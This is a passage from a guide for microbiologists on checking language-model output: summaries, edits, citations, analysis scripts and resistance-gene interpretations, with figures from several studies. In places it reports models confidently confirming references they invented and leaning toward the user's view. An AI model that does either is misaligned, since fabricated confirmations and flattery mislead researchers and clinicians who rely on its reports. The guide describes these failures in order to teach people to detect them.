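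Harris and colleagues also had five people without public health training answer 600 of the multiple-choice questions using a search engine, and encouraged them to spend no more than two minutes on each. They got 88% right. This suggests that a two-minute search is a decent check on a low-risk explanation, but that the person doing it will sometimes reach the wrong answer. The participants also had seven options to choose from, which someone checking a chatbot's paragraph would not have.

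The models in that study are now old. *AI in respiratory care* compares six newer ones, including ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3, on questions about the GOLD report, a widely used guideline on chronic lung disease. The models answered between 87.6% and 96.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and between 73.8% and 89.0% of their open-ended answers were rated high quality. The two studies graded free text differently, so the figures do not show how much models have improved. Both studies show that multiple-choice scores are a poor way to choose a model for writing explanations. Gemini 3 had the lowest multiple-choice score of the six but the highest share of high-quality open-ended answers. GPT-4.5 led on PubHealthBench's multiple-choice questions but fell well behind o1 in free text.

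Guidance also changes. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes PubHealthBench, reports that PubHealthBench's guidance dates from 8 January 2025. A model can match that version perfectly and still be wrong if the guidance has since changed. To check anything official, the reader needs the current page and its date rather than a textbook.

Explanations that compare two sets of rules need more care than explanations of one. *Sino-US-DrugQA* (Fu, Chen and Lu, July 2026) tested four models on 11,444 multiple-choice questions about how the United States and China regulate drugs and related products. Most concerned one country, but about a third required a comparison. One comparison question is about the qualifications of staff in quality roles, for whom American rules require a suitable combination of education, training and experience, while Chinese rules specify a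 degree in certain fields and five years' experience.

The four models scored between 83.2% and 86.4% overall. All of them did worse on comparisons than on single-country questions, with drops of 4.4 to 9.0 percentage points. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest drop, from 89.4% to 80.4%.

The questions may account for some of this. Two regulatory experts reviewed a sample and agreed on whether a comparison was sound only 72.5% of the time, against at least 88.9% for the other things they judged. If experts disagree about a comparison, a model's answer might be defensible even when it is marked wrong. The DeepSeek model had the smallest drop, but DeepSeek's models also helped write and screen the questions, which could have favoured it.

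Asking about each country separately did not make the models more accurate. On 538 similar items that covered each country independently, they scored between 79.6% and 84.2%, about the same as on comparisons. But separate answers are easier to check, because each can be checked against that country's official document, and the user can then make the comparison herself. The same applies to a microbiologist who wants to know how European and American thresholds for a susceptibility test differ.

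### Edits

With an edit, the thing to compare is the author's own draft. Suppose a microbiologist has written:

> In our collection, bacteria that carried the plasmid were more often resistant to gentamicin.

She asks a model to make the sentence more direct and gets:

> Carrying the plasmid makes bacteria resistant to gentamicin.

The new sentence is shorter and reads better, but it turns an association found in one set of samples into a causal claim. The plasmid may not carry a gentamicin resistance gene. Perhaps most of the bacteria with the plasmid belonged to a single strain whose resistance comes from a gene on its chromosome. If the author reads the edit only for style, she will approve it.

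Peters and Chin-Yee found a real case of this when they had models summarise research. One abstract reported that, among women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". This wording turned an association in a group of women into advice that any woman with that history might follow, expecting it to work.

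They looked for three kinds of change in summaries, and an author can look for the same three in an edit:

- a claim about some cases becomes a claim about all of them ("62% of the isolates" becomes "the isolates");
- a past result becomes a present fact ("was" becomes "is");
- a finding becomes a recommendation ("the test detected" becomes "laboratories should use").

A change from association to cause also belongs on the list. A practical check is to underline every word or phrase in the draft that limits a claim, such as "may", "in our collection", "associated with" or a percentage, and find its counterpart in the edited version. A missing counterpart is either a mistake or a decision that the author should make herself. A word processor's comparison function can find the altered sentences, so she does not have to reread the whole paper for this.

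Sharpton and colleagues suggest telling the model to preserve the author's meaning and to flag anything substantive it adds. They also distinguish between using a model as a scaffold, which helps researchers express their own ideas, and as a crutch, which generates content that they edit lightly. The claim comparison works only when the model is used as a scaffold. If the model wrote the paragraph, there is no draft to compare it with, so the author has to check each sentence against her data.

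A model can also help find inconsistencies. By the tenth revision, the methods section may give one threshold while the supplement or the code gives another. Auslander recommends asking a model to look for such mismatches, but only after the human authors have done all they can, and confirming each suggested correction before making it. Dismissing a false alarm takes a minute, and finding a real mismatch may spare the authors from having to publish a correction.

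### Summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how far summaries go beyond the research, using 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made any of the three changes listed above, such as dropping the number of patients or turning a result into advice. Some of the original abstracts already contained broad conclusions, so these set the baseline. They also tried different requests, including one to avoid introducing any inaccuracies.

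These are the results for 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 contained a broad conclusion to begin with:

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, plain request | Summaries with a broad conclusion, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model here except Claude. In the main analysis, which covered all ten models' summaries of abstracts, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction might work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, though they did not test this.

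Their strict measure counts even a change from "bariatric surgery was associated with" less cancer to "is associated with" less cancer, which would mislead few doctors. Other cases are more serious. One trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them. A doctor who read only the summary would not learn how short the trial was or which doses it tested. So the table overstates how many summaries would do harm, but the problem it measures is real. Someone should repeat the test on current models.

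Lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. Chat websites often do not let users change this setting, so it is mostly useful to people who access a model through their own software.

Everyone else can check the summary against the abstract, comparing who took part, what they received, for how long, and which verb connects the treatment to the result. This takes far less time than reading the paper, and it also catches the most common change that Peters and Chin-Yee found, the loss of a quantity such as "many" or "75%".

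### Auditing the citations

A summary of many papers brings a second problem, since the reader has to trust the references as well as the wording. Ang and colleagues set out what an author should check for each one. It comes down to three questions, in this order:

1. **Does the source exist?** Search for the title in PubMed or on the journal's website.
2. **Are its details right?** Compare the authors, year, journal, web address and identifying numbers with the journal's own page.
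3. **Does it support this claim?** Open the paper and find the passage or table that says what the sentence says.

Suppose a draft states that a resistance gene spreads between hospitals on plasmids, and cites a paper for it. The title is in PubMed and the number leads to the right page, so the reference passes the first two checks. But the paper reports that the gene was on a plasmid in bacteria from one hospital, and suggests in its discussion that the plasmid might spread. The writer should weaken the sentence or find another source. A reference can also fail this check because the paper studied a different species, which is easy to miss when the gene has the same name in both.

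Ang and colleagues propose four grades for audited citations. A citation is reliable if the source is real, relevant and supports the claim, and partially reliable if it supports only part of it. It is unsupported if the source is weakly relevant or does not match, and unsafe if it is fabricated or seriously misleading. They also advise keeping a record of the audit, so a co-author can see which references someone has opened.

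The person doing the audit should never ask the model that supplied a reference whether the reference is real. Sharpton and colleagues warn that the model will confidently confirm references it made up.

Newer models still fabricate references, so the first question remains necessary. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an early test by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. In Seifi and Seyfi's test of newer models, more than a quarter of the references did not exist. The two tests covered different subjects, so they do not show that models have got worse. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 references from ten models, concludes that improvement depends on the company that makes the model.

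That audit also tried two shortcuts. The first, keeping only references that three or more models agreed on, raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Agreement between models is usually weak evidence, but it is stronger here because several models are unlikely to invent the same paper. The second was a program that uses only the text of a reference. Given one fabricated and one genuine reference, it would rate the fabricated one as more suspicious about 83% of the time, even when both came from a model it had not been trained on. One clue it used was a short author list.

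Either shortcut could help an editor who has to screen thousands of references, but an author with forty should look up each one. About one in 23 of the references that three models agreed on was still wrong, and a PubMed search will usually show whether a reference is correct.

A reference that matches nothing in a database may still be real. It may contain a human error, or it may cite one of the foreign-language journals or news reports that databases miss. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) therefore treats the rate of unmatched references before language models as normal error, and counts only the excess since then as a sign of hallucination. This works for a large body of papers but cannot show whether a particular reference was invented. When a colleague's reference does not turn up, it makes sense to search for its title and first author separately before making an accusation.

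These large audits also leave the third question unanswered. None of them will flag a real paper that an author has cited for a finding it doesn't report, or a real paper about the wrong bacterium, so someone still has to read the paper.

An audit also cannot find papers that the summary omits. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* notes that models favour highly cited work even more than human authors do. A summary of a resistance gene could therefore have forty genuine, well-supported references and still omit the recent study that contradicts them. The author needs to run her own literature search as well, preferably before reading the model's version, while she has no particular account in mind.

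### Code

Unlike prose, code can be tested by running it. A microbiologist who already knows the correct answer for a small dataset can run the model's script on it and see whether she gets that answer, without understanding how the model arrived at the script.

The advantage disappears if the only test is whether the script runs. Ang and colleagues grade code as "unsupported" if it fails or lacks a component it needs, but "unsafe" if it runs and produces misleading results. Treating the second as worse seems right, because a crash wastes a few hours but a miscount can put a false number in a table that nobody has reason to question.

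Here is a small example. A laboratory wants to know what share of its bacteria carry a gene from the CTX-M family, which codes for ESBL enzymes. Its software reports identity (how closely a stretch of DNA matches the reference gene) and coverage (how much of the reference gene the match spans). The laboratory has decided to count a gene if its identity is at least 90% and its coverage at least 80%. Before using the model's script on real data, the microbiologist makes up a table of five isolates, or samples of bacteria:

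| Isolate | Gene found | Identity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | CTX-M-15 | 100% | 100% |
| A | CTX-M-15 (second copy) | 100% | 100% |
| B | CTX-M-15 | 99% | 45% |
| C | CTX-M-27 | 90% | 100% |
| D | CTX-M-15 | 98% | 60% |
| E | None | | |

She works out the answer by hand. Isolates A and C qualify, B and D have only part of the gene, and E has none, so the answer is two out of five, or 40%.

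Each awkward row is there to catch a particular mistake, and each of these mistakes produces a script that runs without complaint:

- If the script ignores coverage, it counts A, B, C and D and reports 80%.
- If it counts rows instead of isolates, it counts A twice and reports 60%.
- If it drops rows with empty cells, E vanishes from the total and it reports two out of four, or 50%.
- If it requires more than 90% identity instead of at least 90%, it misses C and reports 20%.

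Suppose the script makes two of these mistakes at once, counting rows and requiring more than 90%. It misses C but counts A twice, so it still gives the correct result of two out of five, or 40%. The microbiologist should therefore have the script print the names of the isolates as well as the percentage, because seeing "A, A" instead of "A, C" would reveal the error.

Sharpton and colleagues recommend testing boundary values, missing data and empty inputs in this way. C and E cover the first two. She could test the third by running the script on a table with no rows and checking that it reports the problem. They also advise telling the model in the original request what inputs and outputs to expect and how to handle such cases. If she had written "count each isolate once, and keep isolates with no genes in the total", two of the mistakes would have been less likely.

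The model can help write further tests. Auslander suggests using it to list failures typical of the field, such as swapped sample labels, a gene name converted to the wrong catalogue number, or a damaged sequencing file. These tests need checking like any other code. The microbiologist should supply the expected answers, because a model that got the meaning of "share of isolates" wrong in the script may repeat the error in the test.

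Even GPT-5.2 failed nearly a quarter of the Rosalind exercises. Rajesh and colleagues could count its failures because every exercise has a known answer. For a laboratory's own script, somebody has to work out the correct answer before failures can be counted this way.

A script that passes a test on five isolates may still fail on two hundred reports, and Auslander asks for much more than one test. She wants researchers to treat a model's code as they would a contribution from an anonymous stranger, verifying every line, understanding the method and, where possible, having colleagues review the final software. This is probably excessive for a one-off table in an internal meeting, but for a script that will produce published results for years, it is little work compared with retracting them. For scripts between these extremes, a reasonable minimum is a known-answer test, a reading of the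 script by someone who can follow it, and a note of the software versions it ran on.

A known-answer test shows whether the script does what the microbiologist asked, but it cannot catch a mistake in what she asked for. Ang and colleagues give the examples of a script that groups samples incorrectly or uses an unsuitable statistical test. Such a script can calculate everything correctly and still support a false conclusion.

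Auslander would therefore not let a model choose the statistical test. The model may explain common methods and suggest approaches, but the researcher must choose the test before analysing the data. Sharpton and colleagues are a little more permissive. They would treat the model's recommendation as a starting point, have the model list its assumptions, check the method in a textbook or paper, and consult a statistician if the analysis is central to the paper.

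Auslander's rule about timing is worth adopting even if the rest seems too strict, because it also helps when the model's advice is good. A model makes it easy to try one analysis after another until something looks significant. If a researcher runs ten valid, independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, on data with no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

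For similar reasons, Auslander would let a model fix the code that draws a chart but not let it produce or retouch the chart itself. Anyone can rerun the code on the original data and see whether it produces the same chart, but there is no way to retrace what a model did if it smoothed a curve directly.

### What to put in the prompt

Several of the checks above come with an instruction for the model, such as keeping the author's meaning or counting each isolate once. Sharpton and colleagues regard these instructions as the first layer of protection, with checking as the second. They pair four common failures with an instruction for each and with the problem that may remain:

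| Failure | Instruction | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or references | Use only the supplied text, mark anything uncertain and give no citations | The model misreads the supplied text |
| Agreeing with the user | Criticise the idea and give the strongest argument against it | The model still leans towards the user's view, but less obviously |
| Overconfidence | List all assumptions and label the points with low confidence | The labels are themselves unreliable |
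| Good reasoning from a false premise | State the premises, go step by step and flag any unverified fact | The model states a false premise with confidence at the start |

This advice is probably consistent with the finding that asking for accuracy made summaries worse, because it is more specific. "Report all results in the past tense" tells the model exactly what to do, and the user can easily check whether it has complied, while "do not introduce any inaccuracies" gives it nothing definite to do. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers build in an instruction of this kind, although they did not test one.

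The instruction about citations has the strongest evidence. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't ask for them, so all the fabricated references came from prompts that did. Leaving citations out of the request therefore prevents most fabricated references, though it doesn't prevent other invented facts.

There is less evidence for the remaining instructions. Sharpton and colleagues tried 24 prompts on six models and reviewed the output themselves. They report useful results with infrequent errors, but call this an internal check and say that a controlled evaluation is still needed. The instructions are worth following because they take almost no effort, but they don't justify checking the output less.

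Fixed formats are useful when a model has to extract the same details from many documents. A microbiologist might ask for the species, gene, software and database version from each of two hundred reports, and tell the model to write "NR" for any detail a report omits. Missing details are then easier to see than they would be in a prose summary. However, the format does not ensure that the entries are true, and an invented version number can look just like a real one.

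She can test the prompt the same way she tested the script. She picks one report that she knows leaves out the database version and runs the prompt on it several times. If the model fills in a version number even once, the prompt is not ready for the other 199 reports.

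## Checking an interpretation against curated databases

A microbiologist can test a script on five made-up isolates, but she can't test a model's claim about which drugs a real bacterium will survive this way. She has to compare the claim with evidence from outside the model: the sequence data, a curated database and, if the laboratory has run a susceptibility test, its results.

Ang and colleagues give an invented example in which a language model has drafted an interpretation of a bacterial genome report. According to the draft, the isolate contains *blaCTX-M*, is therefore resistant to all beta-lactam antibiotics, and is an outbreak threat. Beta-lactams are a family of antibiotics that includes penicillins, cephalosporins and carbapenems. The prefix *bla* marks a gene for a beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down some or all beta-lactams.

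The genome report supports only the first of the draft's three claims. That claim is also vague, because CTX-M is a family of genes and the draft doesn't name the allele.

### The *blaCTX-M* claim, step by step

The microbiologist starts with the gene call, the software's identification of a stretch of DNA as a particular gene. She runs the genome through a documented tool and notes which allele it reports. The allele matters because related enzymes destroy different drugs. TEM-1, a common beta-lactamase, makes bacteria resistant to ampicillin but not to cefepime, a newer cephalosporin. CTX-M enzymes destroy many cephalosporins as well as penicillins, but they generally leave carbapenems intact. A claim of resistance to "all beta-lactams" is therefore too broad, even if the gene is working perfectly.

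Cheon and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 20,296 bacterial genomes from five species, with laboratory susceptibility results for comparison. When they assumed that a resistance gene affects every drug in its class, genes and test results disagreed in 33.3% of the *E. coli* comparisons. When they matched each allele to the drugs it affects, disagreement fell to 9.3%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from assuming that genes confer resistance they do not, as the draft does.

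Next she checks whether the gene is complete. Sequencing machines often read DNA in short pieces, which software joins into longer stretches called contigs. A gene at the end of a contig may look incomplete because the assembly stopped there, or it may really be broken. In the genomes that Cheon and colleagues studied, 17.3% of resistance genes were within 500 letters of a contig's end. Resistance genes in susceptible bacteria had coverage 4 to 14 percentage points lower than those in resistant bacteria, but the study could not separate broken genes from incomplete assemblies.

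A microbiologist who finds one half-covered CTX-M gene has the same problem. She can resequence the isolate with a method that reads longer pieces, or wait for the susceptibility test. She should also check the assembly for contamination, since the gene may belong to another bacterium in the sample.

She then records the tool, its version, the database release, and the identity and coverage thresholds, because a later release may link the allele to different drugs.

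The species matters because some bacteria normally carry beta-lactamase genes. *E. coli*, for example, has *blaEC*, which does not make it resistant at the gene's normal level of activity. A model given only a list of genes could easily count *blaEC* as another resistance gene.

The gene's location matters mostly for the outbreak claim, because a gene on a plasmid can move to other bacteria, though this is far from showing that patients infected one another. Location is less informative about resistance itself. When Cheon and colleagues trained programs to predict resistance, adding information about plasmids and other mobile DNA did not improve the predictions on average if the programs already had estimates of how active each gene was. It did make a measurable difference for cephalosporins, so it is worth recording for a CTX-M gene.

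Last, she compares the interpretation with the susceptibility test, drug by drug. In 23.9% of comparisons for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections, the bacterium carried a gene that should have conferred resistance but tested susceptible. *Combating antimicrobial resistance through multimodal data via artificial intelligence* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes susceptibility testing as the gold standard, so the test result normally takes precedence. Disagreements are still worth checking, because swapped samples can also cause them.

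Ang and colleagues correct the draft to something like this:

> The genome contains a beta-lactamase gene that could make the isolate resistant to extended-spectrum beta-lactams. Confirming resistance, choosing the right treatment or establishing an outbreak requires further laboratory and epidemiological evidence, and expert review.

This is safe, but it doesn't give a doctor much to work with, and a model could write nearly the same thing about any beta-lactamase gene. Once the checks are complete, the microbiologist can be more specific. Suppose she found a complete *blaCTX-M-15* gene in *E. coli*, and the laboratory tested a cephalosporin (ceftriaxone) and a carbapenem (meropenem):

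> This *E. coli* isolate carries a complete *blaCTX-M-15* gene (tool, database release and thresholds attached). In the susceptibility test it was resistant to ceftriaxone and susceptible to meropenem. These results do not show whether the infection is linked to any other case.

Ang and colleagues would grade the original draft as unsafe. They would call a corrected version reliable only if the evidence behind it is on file, and otherwise partially reliable.

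### What the databases contain

Bacteria become resistant in two main ways that a genome can reveal. They may acquire a resistance gene from another bacterium, or a gene they already have may change slightly, such as by a point mutation, which changes a single letter of DNA. Resistance databases differ in how well they cover acquired genes and changes to existing ones.

| Resource | What it contains | A gap to watch for |
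|---|---|---|
| CARD (Comprehensive Antibiotic Resistance Database) | Resistance genes and mutations, with the mechanisms and drugs linked to them | Its search software does not predict resistance to each antibiotic in the way ResFinder does |
| ResFinder | Acquired resistance genes, with rules for predicting which antibiotics they affect | It needs PointFinder to detect point mutations |
| PointFinder | Point mutations linked to resistance, listed by species | It finds nothing in a species for which it has no list |
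| AMRFinderPlus | A search tool with its own catalogue of resistance genes and point mutations, plus genes for stress response and virulence | It lacks some known mutations, including those behind resistance to nitrofurantoin |

The last gap could affect the patient with the urine infection, since doctors often treat such infections with nitrofurantoin. Cheon and colleagues trained programs that relied on AMRFinderPlus to find genes and mutations, but even the best were nearly useless at predicting nitrofurantoin resistance in *E. coli*.

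### When the database has no entry

Cheon and colleagues also tested ResFinder itself. They ran it on all 20,296 genomes, with PointFinder for the species it covers, and compared the predictions with the laboratory results. They scored it with F1, a measure that penalises both missed resistance and false alarms:

F1 = (2 × true positives) / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

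Suppose 100 isolates are resistant, and a tool finds 80 of them but also calls 20 susceptible isolates resistant. It has 80 true positives, 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, so its F1 is 160 / 200, or 0.80. A perfect tool scores 1, and a tool that finds no resistant isolates scores 0.

ResFinder made predictions for 79 combinations of species and antibiotic. These are the averages for each species, next to those of the programs that Cheon and colleagues trained to use mutations and estimated gene activity as well:

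| Species | ResFinder, mean F1 | Trained programs, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella enterica* | 0.877 | 0.926 |
| *E. coli* | 0.748 | 0.878 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 0.696 | 0.797 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 0.684 | 0.865 |
| *Acinetobacter baumannii* | 0.560 | 0.939 |

In *A. baumannii*, which causes serious hospital infections, ResFinder did worse than a rule that always predicts the more common result for each drug. That rule would have scored 0.655, although this figure covers every drug in the study, including any for which ResFinder made no prediction.

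The worst result was for ciprofloxacin in *A. baumannii*, with an F1 of 0.003. A tool would get about that score if it found one of 600 resistant isolates and had no false positives. Ciprofloxacin is a quinolone, and resistance to quinolones comes mostly from point mutations in the bacterium's own genes. Across the five species, 69% of quinolone-resistant isolates had no acquired gene for quinolone resistance. PointFinder has no list of mutations for *A. baumannii*, so ResFinder could detect almost no ciprofloxacin resistance in that species.

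An empty result can be mistaken for evidence of susceptibility. If a genome report lists no ciprofloxacin resistance, a chatbot asked to summarise it may write "susceptible to ciprofloxacin". But the bacterium could still have a resistance mechanism that the assembly missed or the database doesn't cover. A better summary would be "ResFinder found no acquired gene for ciprofloxacin resistance, and PointFinder does not cover mutations in this species."

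Finding a mutation doesn't prove resistance either. In *E. coli*, 33.0% of isolates with a mutation in *gyrA* alone were resistant to ciprofloxacin, compared with 96.9% of those with mutations in both *gyrA* and *parC*. A summary that mentions "a quinolone resistance mutation" without naming the genes omits information the doctor needs to judge how likely resistance is.

The trained programs are a weaker replacement for ResFinder than their scores indicate, because their training data included close relatives of many of the bacteria they were tested on. When Cheon and colleagues kept related bacteria out of the training data, the overall mean score fell from 0.876 to 0.753. When they tested the programs on 141 *E. coli* isolates from South Korea, the programs wrongly predicted resistance for 59% of the susceptible ones. Most of the training data came from the United States, where resistance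 was more common among the isolates.

Xia and colleagues point out that tools which match sequences against a database cannot identify new resistance genes. Programs trained on known genes can suggest candidates. One such program, HMD-ARG, identified eight possible resistance genes in a *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* isolate from a patient, and growth tests supported the predictions when researchers put the genes into *E. coli*. Xia and colleagues still class the tool as suitable for research only. Because such predictions need experimental testing, a report should list them as candidate genes, never as resistance.

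### Asking the model from memory

A specialist could ask a chatbot instead of checking a database, since the chatbot's training text probably included much of the same literature. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, tested how well this works for the traits of bacterial species, such as their shape or whether they form spores. They tested up to 57 models released between 2023 and 2025, none of which had access to a search engine or a database.

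To test for invented knowledge, they made up 200 species. There were 50 names of each of four kinds:

- pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field";
- Latin-sounding inventions, such as *Solispira lumina*;
- a real genus with an invented species, such as *Mycobacterium ferrum*;
- an invented genus with a real species name, such as *Temporibacter coli*.

For each name, the model had to rate its knowledge as limited, moderate or extensive, or answer "NA" if the species was not real or the model had no information about it. Any answer except "NA" counted as a hallucination, and 33.6% of the answers did. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model, while the full GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names.

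Permission to answer "NA" did little to help a weak model. Another small Llama model accepted 98% of the names with a short prompt and 97.5% with a longer one that explicitly allowed "NA". Only a prompt with detailed criteria for each level of knowledge made much difference, and even then the model accepted 74%.

This test shows whether a model recognises a fake name, but not what it would have written about the fake species. Reporting "limited" knowledge of *Solispira lumina* is a smaller mistake than describing its diet. A laboratory could use the same trick before trusting a model with gene lists, by adding a made-up gene, say *blaZQR-4*, to a list of real ones and asking for the function of each. If the model describes what *blaZQR-4* does, its other descriptions need checking too.

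Münch and colleagues then asked 31 models about 3,876 real species. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each possible answer, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. The models averaged 89.8% on whether a species forms spores, but only 53.0% on whether it forms biofilms, which are layers of bacteria that stick to surfaces. Random guessing would average 50% on a yes-or-no trait. The best models averaged around 75% across all the traits.

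The models' ratings of their own knowledge were somewhat useful. Balanced accuracy averaged 72.6% for species where a model rated its knowledge "limited" and 79.7% where it rated its knowledge "extensive". For Gram staining, a basic test that sorts bacteria by their cell walls, keeping only the "extensive" answers raised the score from 69.5% to 98.1%. For tolerance of extreme environments, the same filter lowered the score by seven points. A high rating is a reason to check an answer later, but not to skip the check.

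Münch and colleagues also used the models to fill gaps in records, producing 1,382 new entries for 253 little-documented species. They checked a sample with an AI system that could search the literature. Of the 26 sampled entries that the models had rated "extensive" and that had a clear result, 21 had direct support. The new entries are therefore useful as a list for experts to confirm, as Münch and colleagues recommend. If someone added them directly to a curated database, about a fifth might be wrong, and the database would be less reliable for checking the next model's answers.

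A more basic limit for anyone treating a patient is that these are traits of species, while resistance varies from one isolate to the next. Even complete information about *E. coli* as a species could leave a model unable to predict whether the isolate on the plate will survive ceftriaxone.

### Giving the model the official rules

A model given the official rules doesn't have to recall them, but it still has to apply them. Giske and colleagues built a custom GPT-4 with the rules of EUCAST, the European committee on susceptibility testing, and tested it on 225 isolates from a laboratory in Zurich. After exclusions, the test produced 862 judgements about whether an isolate had a particular type of resistance.

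For ESBLs, it nearly matched the human experts in sensitivity (the share of ESBL producers caught, 95.4% against 98.0%) but not in specificity (the share of other bacteria correctly cleared, 69.2% against 99.1%). The practical difference is larger than these figures suggest, because about half the isolates in the study made ESBLs. In many laboratories the share would be much lower. Suppose it is 10%, so that 1,000 isolates include 100 ESBL producers and 900 others:

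| | GPT-4 with EUCAST rules | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| ESBL producers caught | 95 | 98 |
| ESBL producers missed | 5 | 2 |
| False alarms | 277 | 8 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 26% | 92% |

GPT-4 misses only three more ESBL producers than the experts do, but about three-quarters of its alarms are false. Giske and colleagues intended it as a first screen, with a confirmatory test after every alarm. 372 isolates would need that test, compared with 106 for the experts, and the extra tests take time and money. If doctors acted on the alarms without confirmation, up to 277 patients could get a broader antibiotic than they needed.

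Some of the false alarms arose because GPT-4 tended to report an ESBL when a bacterium was resistant to amoxicillin but susceptible to amoxicillin combined with clavulanic acid, which blocks many beta-lactamases. A narrow-spectrum enzyme is enough to explain that pattern. The *blaCTX-M* draft made much the same error when it treated evidence of one beta-lactamase as evidence of resistance to far more drugs.

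The averages also hide differences between species. In *E. coli*, GPT-4 caught only 86.4% of the ESBL producers. In *Klebsiella*, it caught all of them but correctly ruled out ESBL in only 61.9% of the other isolates. It did much better on carbapenemases, the enzymes that break down carbapenems, with 100% sensitivity and 98.8% specificity. Only 23 isolates in the study had one, so that result could be partly luck.

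Asking again often led GPT-4 to correct itself, but Giske and colleagues scored only the first answers, so their study doesn't show how many right answers would have become wrong after a second request. GPT-4's repeat runs were also less consistent on ESBLs than overall, agreeing in 74.4% of cases, compared with 94.0% for the experts.

This version of GPT-4 dates from November 2023, so its 277 false alarms are not a forecast for a current model. GPT-5 raised hardly any in Bogotá, although its task was easier. But even a model with a specificity of 95% would raise 45 false alarms among the same 1,000 isolates. A laboratory that wants to use a model should measure its specificity on local isolates and calculate how many false alarms to expect at the local rate of resistance.

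### Systems that retrieve evidence and check their own claims

Looking up every claim by hand uses up much of the time a model saves, so some developers try to automate the lookup and the checking.

*BIOGEN* (Hossain, Shoeibi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for interpreting groups of bacterial genes that become more or less active together, for example during exposure to an antibiotic. One component collects abstracts from PubMed and records from UniProt, a protein database. A small language model, Mistral 7B, uses them to write an interpretation. Three "critics" then score the interpretation. One checks its identifying numbers against the retrieved records, one compares its meaning with the evidence, and one looks for unsupported claims.

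For one group of *Salmonella* genes, Mistral without these additions linked *STM2697* and *STM2722* to transcription and translation, the processes by which a cell makes proteins. BIOGEN linked the same two genes to iron uptake and supplied PubMed and UniProt numbers, so a reader can at least check its account.

Hossain and colleagues report a hallucination rate of zero for BIOGEN on all five datasets, compared with 10% for Mistral alone on the *Salmonella* data. They also compared BIOGEN with four general-purpose agent frameworks that used the same model and evidence, and only BIOGEN had a rate of zero on every dataset.

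These figures mean much less than they seem to, because an interpretation passed if it contained at least one identifying number in the right format, anywhere in the text. A page with one valid reference and a dozen unsupported sentences would pass. There were ten interpretations per dataset, so the 10% for Mistral alone is a single failure. The other nine passed even though Mistral had no records to cite, which suggests that the test is easy to pass. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that it measures traceability and does not check the facts.

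In a separate analysis in the paper, 99.7% of the 372 records that BIOGEN retrieved for the *Salmonella* genes did not mention the gene they were supposed to support. Most were about the organism or a general process. Someone who followed a reference would usually find a real paper on roughly the right subject, so a citation audit would catch the problem only at its third question, whether the source supports the claim.

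BIOGEN's confidence labels can also mislead. BIOGEN labelled the iron uptake interpretation "High confidence" with a score of only 0.45 out of 1, because it assigns labels by comparing an interpretation only with others from the same run. In one *E. coli* dataset, it labelled all ten interpretations "High confidence" with a mean score of 0.353. Hossain and colleagues explain that the labels are relative, but a microbiologist who sees only the label would reasonably assume the claim is probably true.

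It also isn't clear which part of BIOGEN makes it useful. With retrieval but no critics, every interpretation had an identifier in one test and none did in another. The paper credits retrieval after the first test and the critics after the second.

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, take a more promising approach, although they tested it on medical diagnosis and not on microbes. Their system, GLEAN, checks each step of an AI agent's reasoning against written guidelines. The agent works through a patient's history, examination, blood tests and scans, and reaches a diagnosis. GLEAN then does the following:

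1. It retrieves guidelines for that diagnosis.
2. A language model judges whether each step fits the guidelines, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes the step's rating, *s*.
3. GLEAN converts each rating to log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) and adds up the results, halving the weight of a step for every step that follows it.
4. A statistical model, fitted to 100 cases with known answers, turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.
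5. If the result is too uncertain, GLEAN retrieves another guideline and also checks how well the steps fit rival diagnoses.

A rating above 0.5 raises the total, a rating below 0.5 lowers it, and a rating of 0.5 leaves it unchanged. Suppose there is a single guideline, and the history is rated 0.8, the examination 0.3 and the scan 0.9. The converted ratings are 1.39, −0.85 and 2.20. The weighted total is 0.25 × 1.39 − 0.5 × 0.85 + 2.20, or about 2.1. The examination's poor fit lowers the total, but the scan's high rating more than offsets it.

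Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on three abdominal diseases, using hospital records and two versions of the Qwen language model. They measured how often it ranked a correct diagnosis above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With the larger model, GLEAN scored 0.986 for diverticulitis, 0.958 for cholecystitis and 0.906 for pancreatitis. Another method, which ran the agent repeatedly and counted how often its answers agreed, scored 0.913, 0.849 and 0.823.

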